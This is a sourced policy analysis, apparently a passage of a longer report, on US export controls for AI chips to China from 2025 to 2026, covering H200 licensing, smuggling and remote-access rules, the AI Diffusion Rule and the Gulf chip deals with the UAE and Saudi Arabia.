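Trump took that advice on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Reuters, in Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), called it roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Four days earlier, six senators from both parties had introduced a bill that would have made the government refuse, for at least 30 months, to license any chip stronger than those already permitted.

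The government's charge changed from 15 per cent of revenue to a 25 per cent import duty. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia ships them to the United States for inspection, the government charges the duty there, and the chips then go on to China. The chips probably take this detour because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The new tariff and the new export rule use the same performance thresholds, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

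That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Until then, officials had applied a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse an application. Under the new rule, they would judge each application for China on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, well below the limit. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, is just below it at about 20,900.

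An exporter has to certify several things:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and the factories will not divert capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment.

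The 50 per cent cap applies to each product separately and does not limit China's total computing power. Because it is based on all the H200s that American customers have received, it allows China to buy many of these older chips, which sold well in the United States. A Chinese company could apply to install H200s in China, but officials would still presume denial if it wanted them for a data centre in another country.

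### Permission, licences and deliveries

Nvidia needed more than American permission to get H200s into Chinese data centres. In December 2025 it told Chinese clients that it aimed to start shipping the chips by mid-February, and Reuters' sources expected it to ship 40,000 to 80,000 from existing stock. One source said the plan depended on government approval. Chinese officials were holding emergency meetings about whether to allow the imports.

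By July 2026 the Commerce Department had granted licences for sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). But Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that "very few shipments" had taken place under the licences, and described the quantity as "trivial".

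The first sizeable deliveries came in August, after Beijing started to issue import licences case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

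Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published by CNA). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, one source said, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts are more consistent with the deliveries than with the stockpile. The company reported $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter ended 25 October. That figure covers the whole Hopper family of chips, not only the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Based on CNA's prices, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China in late 2025, or $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, about a tenth of the reported stockpile. Nvidia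 may have booked the rest in other quarters or not yet booked it, or the anonymous sources may be wrong about the size of the stockpile.

Nvidia then stopped the sales from the American side. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that she gave no reason. Huang had resigned days earlier over his relationship with a former executive of a customer under investigation for breaking the export rules. He was back within two weeks, but Congress had become much more hostile to the company.

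### What the H200s would do to the ratio

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 make it possible to work out how much these numbers matter. They come to about 14 million H100-equivalents for five big American companies and 1 million for all Chinese companies. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so it counts as one. If N million H200s enter China and nothing else changes:

ratio = 14 ÷ (1 + N)

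| H200s in use in China | Where the number comes from | US to China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 14 to 1 |
| 50,000 | Five companies with 10,000 each | 13.3 to 1 |
| 200,000 | Upper limit of Beijing's approvals, as reported in July | 11.7 to 1 |
| 600,000 | The stockpile in Hong Kong | 8.8 to 1 |
| 1 million | Ten companies with their full American allowance | 7 to 1 |

The chips that companies are known to have received barely change the ratio, but the full allowance would halve it. Counting Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips as Chinese from the start would lower the first figure to 8.4 to 1. Adding the 600,000 would then lower it to 6.2 to 1.

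The table overstates the effect of the sales because it assumes that American compute stays constant. World compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. If the American stock grew as fast, it would reach about 36 million H100-equivalents. If China added only Huawei's 2026 output, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100-equivalents, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would widen to about 19 to 1 without the stockpile and 15 to 1 with it. On these assumptions, sales on this scale slow the growth of the American lead but don't reverse it. They still help China substantially, since 600,000 H200s provide about two-thirds as much compute as the chips Huawei can make in a year, and are better for training.

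### The case for selling

Huang argues that a ban leaves Huawei without competition in its home market, so it can sell in volume, improve its chips and later challenge Nvidia abroad. If Chinese developers keep buying Nvidia's hardware, he says, they will keep writing software for it. The administration adopted a version of this argument. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware, officials had concluded that they could slow China's push for independence by selling it chips one generation behind the best.

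The best evidence that American chip sales hurt Huawei is a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering making buyers take a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200 purchase. They probably would not have considered this if they thought American imports were harmless to Huawei. Huang says the controls reduced Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Huawei has taken some of that business.

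But the same evidence shows why the plan has trouble working, because buyers can become dependent on American chips only if their government permits it. By July 2026, according to a report by The Information cited by CNA, Chinese officials were telling companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training and should prefer Chinese processors for inference. China would then get American chips for the work that Huawei's chips do worst while Huawei kept its protected market for the rest, which is nearly the opposite of what the sellers wanted.

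Supporters also say that revenue from China pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* presents this argument alongside Huang's. Nvidia's accounts give it little support so far. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of the company's revenue for the quarter, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier to $65.3 billion. Huang has valued the whole Chinese AI market at $50 billion, which would matter more, but neither government has been willing to open all of it.

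### The case against

Opponents of the sales argue that each H200 sold gives away part of the only American advantage that lasts, because chips are hard to copy. A rival can distil a model or learn a method from a published paper, but it can't get a modern chip factory that way. Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor of the December 2025 bill, credited much of the American lead to "our dominance of global compute power", Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

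Much of the evidence that the shortage hurts China comes from what its companies pay for chips and how many they order. The price of an eight-chip H200 server on the unofficial market roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, workstation cards that the export rules still allow, although Nvidia had indicated that buyers might get only 5 to 10 per cent of their orders. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported the figures. Companies that expect rationing often order more than they need, so the total probably overstates demand, but these three would not order weak cards if Huawei could supply enough good ones.

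Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of supplying controlled American chips as "huge, really huge". The same executive dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts at self-sufficiency. Both have an interest in the sale, since the executive wants the chips and Anthropic wants to stop it. Anthropic also argues against Huang by pointing out that Beijing launched its main programmes for a domestic chip industry years before the first American controls, so there is little reason to think that it would abandon them in return for access to Nvidia.

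Huang replies that the restrictions have not slowed Chinese AI, and the small gap between the best American and Chinese models gives his claim some support. The H200 sales cannot settle the argument, because too few chips arrived to slow Huawei or to speed up Chinese models in any way an outsider could measure. The evidence so far favors opponents of the sales, mainly because the sellers' case depended on Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing did not cooperate.

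### Whether denial held

O'Keefe and Amodei assumed in 2024 that democracies would keep withholding advanced chips once they saw what was at stake, but the American government eased its controls during 2025. After tightening the rules for the H20 in April, it relaxed them in July, and in December it permitted sales of the H200, a far stronger chip. It kept its ban on selling Blackwell and later chips throughout. Altman had asked for clear export rules, but Nvidia, its customers and Congress could not have predicted these rules even a few months ahead.

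Few H200s entered the mainland all the same, which is what denial was meant to achieve, but this was mostly because Beijing refused the chips. None of the four 2024 texts considered that a rival might protect its own industry by turning down hardware it needed. The United States also doesn't control whether Beijing keeps refusing. If the stockpile in Hong Kong is as large as Reuters' sources say, a decision in Beijing to admit it could bring in more computing power than all the licensed deliveries so far.

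Congress may soon make the policy steadier. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed in early December 2026 to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act, which was not yet law, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to have a weaker measure removed from that year's defence bill.

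Trump told Fox News in November that he would let China have Blackwells "in two years or three years", because Nvidia would have something better by then. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029, so the decision would probably fall to his successor. As with the H20 and the H200, his reasoning is that a chip is safe to sell once a newer one replaces it. Under that policy China would always be a generation or two behind, but the chips it could buy would keep getting stronger. Proponents of the strategy in 2024 wanted to deny China the computing power to build dangerous systems, and a rule tied to Nvidia's product cycle sets no limit on that computing power.

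## Smuggled chips and rented computing abroad

Chinese companies have also obtained American computing power without a licence, in two ways. In diversion, a buyer in a permitted country orders controlled chips and ships them on to China. In remote access, the chips stay in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, and a Chinese company uses them over a network. An engineer training a model might notice little difference, but American law treated the two very differently until November 2026.

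### Why one route was illegal and the other mostly was not

Export controls cover the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. Anyone who knowingly ships a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks them, even if the chip passes through other countries first. But when a Chinese company rents time on a chip abroad, only data crosses the border. BIS had long advised cloud companies that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

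BIS narrowed the gap in October 2023, when it barred exports to third countries of advanced chips that were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. ByteDance could no longer buy the best Nvidia chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. But the rule did not mention renting, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a Malaysian company could apparently still buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance.

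In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was now a "red flag" for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Sellers must look more closely at a sale that raises a red flag, but BIS did not ban ordinary commercial rental.

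### How many chips were smuggled

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. CNAS relied largely on public evidence, such as press investigations of smuggling networks, and gave a range because no one can count the trade directly.

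Epoch AI's later median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, is much higher, but CNAS counted chips smuggled in a single year, whereas Epoch AI measured computing power accumulated over a longer period and counted each B200 as more than two H100s. If Epoch AI's median is right, smuggled chips made up about 40 per cent of the compute in Chinese hands. Chinese companies obtained the rest, about a million H100-equivalents, by other means.

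Either estimate could be far from the true number. Reporters and investigators miss some deals, which makes a count of reported cases too low. But brokers have reasons to exaggerate their stock, and several may offer the same consignment, which pushes the count up. Trade records don't solve this problem, because they don't show whether a chip that entered Malaysia legally is still running there or has gone on to China.

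### The prosecutions

American court cases give a firmer, though low, minimum. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case over exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

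The largest case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. They did not charge the company itself. They alleged in the indictment that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for buyers in China, and that the defendants had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. According to the prosecutors, at least $510 million worth of servers were sent on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

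H200s sold for about $37,500 each in China in late 2025. At that price, $160 million would buy about 4,000 chips, $510 million about 14,000 and $2.5 billion about 67,000. The conversion is rough, since the servers may have held other chips and sold for less outside China. Still, if the prosecutors are right about the $510 million, one network moved more chips in weeks than CNAS's lower bound for the whole of 2024. That makes the bottom of the CNAS range hard to believe, but it is little help in judging the top.

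### Renting in Southeast Asia

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. The practice had grown since April, when Washington restricted the H20. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far above their usual economic rank.

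Renting had practical advantages over smuggling. A data centre abroad could openly buy the newest Nvidia systems in large numbers, with the manufacturer's support, and its Chinese customers did not have to trust a broker. They could also use chips that no one was allowed to sell in China, including Blackwells.

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. On that forecast, rented compute would grow faster in 2027 than the combined supply from smuggling, licensed imports and Huawei's production.

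Singh also mentions a post on X in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The claim remains unproven. Even if it is true, the companies may not have broken the law, because they could have rented the chips abroad.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Such a rule applies before the public has commented on it, and comments on this one are open until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the new control as "a logical extension" of the existing ones. Its main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives,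 or will give, companies from certain countries more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) of computing power. It covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China.

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of an H100 gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware.

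| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

About 750 H100s is very little for a company that trains large models. Providers can't easily avoid the limit by splitting capacity between sites, because BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning separate sites that share work over a network. To rent out 600,000 H100-equivalents while staying under the limit, providers would need about 800 unconnected sites, which would be of little use for a large training run.

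Suppliers must now obtain a data centre's own checks on the companies that rent its chips, including who owns or controls them. If the centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies to a data centre whose non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company.

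The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator bought chips for other customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, BIS counts this as a new "transfer" that needs a licence. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which legal prohibition these licences would lift. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, and nobody yet knows how many it will approve.

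A separate provision on diversion now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, but exempts American companies. BIS has also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system.

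### Exemptions and gaps

Companies with American headquarters do not need the new licences for the five countries if their suppliers file monthly reports. The exemption covers only those licences, so an American cloud company can still install chips in Malaysia but needs permission to rent more than the threshold amount of computing to a Chinese customer.

The rental control has its own exemption for computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. ByteDance may benefit more than most companies, because its business depends on recommender systems. Compliance will be difficult to check from outside, because the chips that rank videos could train a language model at other times.

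The biggest gap is in the United States itself. National Law Review notes that the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so as written it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre. The US government can monitor such a centre more easily than one in Johor, but the Chinese company would get the same computing power.

The rule may also face a challenge in court. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud services, but Congress never passed it. WilmerHale sees this as a reason to doubt that BIS already had that power.

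BIS also now maintains that its 2023 control always applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. On this reading, an exporter in 2024 needed a licence to knowingly supply a centre that rented 60 per cent of its capacity to ByteDance, but not one that rented it 40 per cent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Most of the industry understood renting to be legal, and BIS itself had described it that way, but no court has yet ruled on whether all of it was.

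### Megaspeed and the timing

In May 2025, BIS promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, but it issued no replacement for eighteen months. According to *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the delay allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

The delay ended because of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. Megaspeed was the customer at the centre of Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it broke the export rules, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips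 may have gone to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls, and the authorities have announced no finding against it.

The case shows why the rule deals with smuggling and renting together. A company that rents out chips in Singapore to Chinese customers looks much like one that sends chips to China, and an inspector has to find the machines to tell the two apart.

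It also exposed a dispute within the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department, which had the power to decide, had not done so. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, then unusually attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Commerce, which will have to enforce the rule and decide the licences, has thus publicly distanced itself from it.

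### Reactions abroad

On 17 November, China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said Beijing would take "necessary measures", without naming any. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the rule went against the consensus the two countries had reached. President Trump was on his way to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen at the time.

Malaysia began tightening its oversight before the rule appeared. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, so the other host governments also have a reason to tighten their oversight.

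Some Chinese developers are preparing to use domestic chips instead. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, although its earlier attempt to train a model on Ascend chips failed. Most other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for training.

### How much of the denial leaked

Combining these estimates with Epoch AI's figures for Chinese ownership and Huawei's output gives a rough total for the end of 2026. If rented computing makes up a quarter of that total, it equals a third of the computing from all other sources.

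| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | 1,000,000 |
| Made by Huawei in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Rented abroad | 850,000 |
| Total | 3,390,000 |

On these figures, smuggling and renting supply about 45 per cent of the compute that Chinese companies can use, which gives them 80 per cent more than they would otherwise have. Assuming that the American stock grew as fast as the world's, the five big American companies still have about 11 times as much compute as Chinese companies, rather than the 19 times they would have without smuggling and renting. The smuggled and rented chips probably matter even more for training, since they are Nvidia chips, which are better at it than Huawei's.

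The smuggling estimate is the least reliable number in the table. Doubling it lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1, and removing it raises the ratio to 14 to 1. The table leaves out chips smuggled during 2026, licensed H200s and the output of Huawei's Chinese rivals, all of which would add to China's total. It may also count some chips twice, if analysts mistook machines that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia for machines smuggled into China. The rental share is a forecast made before the rule, and the Institute for Progress may have defined China's total differently.

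Renting is also easier to stop than smuggling. Washington can end a rental by refusing a licence and threatening the data centre's future supply, but it can't recall a chip that is already in China. If the rule ended all the renting in the table, the ratio would rise from 11 to 1 to about 14 to 1. To raise it further, Washington would have to stop new smuggling and wait for the chips already smuggled to become obsolete.

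## Allies, the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf chip deals

American licences alone cannot keep advanced chips from China, because allies make the chips and much of the chipmaking equipment. The strategy therefore needed a coalition. Situational Awareness described an "alliance of democracies" with a healthy lead as the main, and perhaps only, hope for safety.

Amodei also wanted to win over more countries by offering them a share of AI's benefits. This offer works only if members of the coalition get something that outsiders can't. In practice, the United States could offer American chips and, later, American models.

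These two aims conflict. A few rich democracies make chipmaking equipment, but the countries a coalition might win over with benefits include autocracies and places where smugglers operate. The more chips the United States sends them, the harder it becomes to keep chips from adversaries. In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to settle how many chips each country could have.

### The three tiers of January 2025

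On 13 January 2025 BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It extended licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to the whole world but relaxed them for some countries. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the American law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the rule's three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists about 120 countries as subject to a cap.

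| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies | Almost no limits | Generally no limits |
| Middle | About 120 countries | Allowed up to caps | Only companies from the top tier could send them, to secure facilities |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, others under US arms embargoes, and Macau | Normally refused | Refused |

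The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. All are democracies, and they include every foreign country O'Keefe listed as important to the chip supply chain. But BIS chose them for their export controls. It put Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal, in the middle tier because it thought their governments had not yet done enough to control advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were in the same tier.

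A buyer in a middle-tier country could import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders counted towards a national cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve applications below that cap and refuse those above it.

A data-centre operator from a middle-tier country could get more chips by applying for approved status, which required physical security, staff checks and audits. Its quota would not count towards its country's cap. BIS set these quotas to keep the operator's clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead of about two years over China. With this rule, the American government sought a lead of about one year over most of the world, including some of its treaty allies.

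Companies from the top tier could build in middle-tier countries under a different approval. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export rules for requiring a company to keep its computing power in particular places.

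The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS claimed authority even over models that foreign companies had trained abroad on American-controlled chips, although Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so a strong open-weight release from a Chinese company could have freed some American models from the controls.

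### The objections and the late repeal

The caps gave middle-tier governments a reason to adopt American-style controls, since doing so might get them more chips. But they also treated some US allies worse than others. A German company could buy as many chips as it could afford, while a Polish one shared a national cap with its competitors, though both countries belonged to NATO and the European single market.

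Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The law firm O'Melveny reports that when BIS withdrew its support, it cited industry complaints that the restrictions suppressed innovation, impeded access to world markets, and hampered diplomacy with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Partner governments had also protested.

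The Bureau of Industry and Security had given companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Shortly before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, which remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Many accounts wrongly date the repeal to May 2025.

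BIS filed the formal repeal on 16 November 2026 as part of its rule on rented computing. It wrote there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reported. Morrison Foerster notes that companies had been unsure until then which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, because some parts restated earlier guidance. The repeal removed the control on model weights but kept an exception for chips sent to manufacturers and the worldwide reach of American rules over advanced chips made abroad.

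The caps never took effect, so nobody can say whether they would have worked. Dropping them helped allies such as Poland, whose companies could keep buying chips without a quota. The Gulf states gained less. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that older licence requirements for certain Middle Eastern countries remained. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that still needed licences for advanced chips before November 2026. Without a general formula, Gulf governments had to negotiate directly with Washington.

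### The deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

On 15 May 2025, in the same week as the announcement on the Diffusion Rule, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would build it and run it with American partners, starting with 1 gigawatt. American cloud companies could use it to serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area with almost half the world's population.

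The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both it and the United States promised tighter checks on customers. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres through the Stargate project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

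Saudi Arabia launched its own company, Humain, in the same month. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain's agreement with Nvidia covers 18,000 chips initially and up to 500 megawatts over five years. Humain is effectively a state company. Since November 2026, the sovereign wealth fund has held 51 per cent and the national oil company, Saudi Aramco, 49 per cent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

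The first large licences took another six months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

In Humain's later orders, 14 megawatts will run about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300s, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 80 megawatts, and the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 86,000. The Diffusion Rule's national cap would have allowed fewer than 15,000 B300s in three years, less than half the number in each licence.

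This comparison exaggerates how much the deals departed from the old rule, because American companies could have built in the UAE under their separate 7 per cent allowance. On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, 7 per cent of the chips owned by the five largest of these companies is nearly a million H100-equivalents, far more than the first 200 megawatts would hold. The bigger change was that companies controlled by Gulf governments could now buy large numbers of chips themselves.

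| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 gigawatts, with 1 gigawatt first | Up to 500 megawatts with Nvidia; Humain aims for 3 gigawatts in all by 2030 |
| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips |
| Position in late 2026 | First 200 megawatts nearly finished, according to an executive | First Nvidia and AMD systems running |
| Next | The other 800 megawatts of the first phase | 14 megawatts in late 2026, 70 from mid-2027 |

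Humain's cloud was serving customers on Nvidia B300s and AMD chips by early September 2026, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. The company wants 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, but the expansion it agreed with Nvidia in October 2026 covers only 84 megawatts, about 5 per cent of that.

Reports on the Abu Dhabi campus differ slightly. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state AI company says that work "never stopped" and that the 200-megawatt phase is almost complete. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, found that the phase's progress was unclear in late October and that the rest of the campus was still only planned. Even if the executive is right, the UAE has built about 4 per cent of what the two presidents announced.

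### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the Abu Dhabi project and showed its location on a map. Reuters confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

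Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the remaining capacity would probably go to several sites around the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

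Dispersing the data centres makes them harder to destroy but less useful for a training run that needs many thousands of closely connected chips. This drawback matters less for serving customers, the main purpose announced in 2025. The effect of dispersal on cost and timing is still unknown.

### Aschenbrenner's warning and Amodei's memo

Aschenbrenner wanted the largest clusters built in the United States, or at least in close democratic allies, rather than in dictatorships that offered easy money and quick permits. He worried that a host government could steal the weights and pass them to China, or seize the data centre once the race became tense. Even an unspoken threat to do so would give a dictator influence over AGI.

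The conditions on the Abu Dhabi campus address part of this problem. American companies will be among its main users, so they can watch for missing chips and suspicious customers. But a data centre needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, and customer checks can't stop a government from seizing a building on its own territory. The UAE's best reason not to do this is that it depends on the United States for new chips and military protection. That reason is strong today, but it would be weaker in the situation Aschenbrenner had in mind, where one stolen system could be worth more than all future chip deliveries.

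The project's size limits the risk for now. The first 200 megawatts would provide perhaps a fifth of the computing power of the largest American data centre, so a company is unlikely to train its strongest model there. A full gigawatt would be comparable to the largest centre operating today.

Aschenbrenner did not foresee that a third country would bomb the data centres, which was the first danger to materialise. As far as anyone knows, the Gulf governments honoured their agreements.

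Wired reported in July 2025 that Amodei had told Anthropic's staff the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that a business could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He still thought it dangerous to build the largest training clusters in the Gulf, but he saw purely financial investment as different. Other companies seemed willing to build there, and he thought Anthropic had to make up for the resulting disadvantage somehow.

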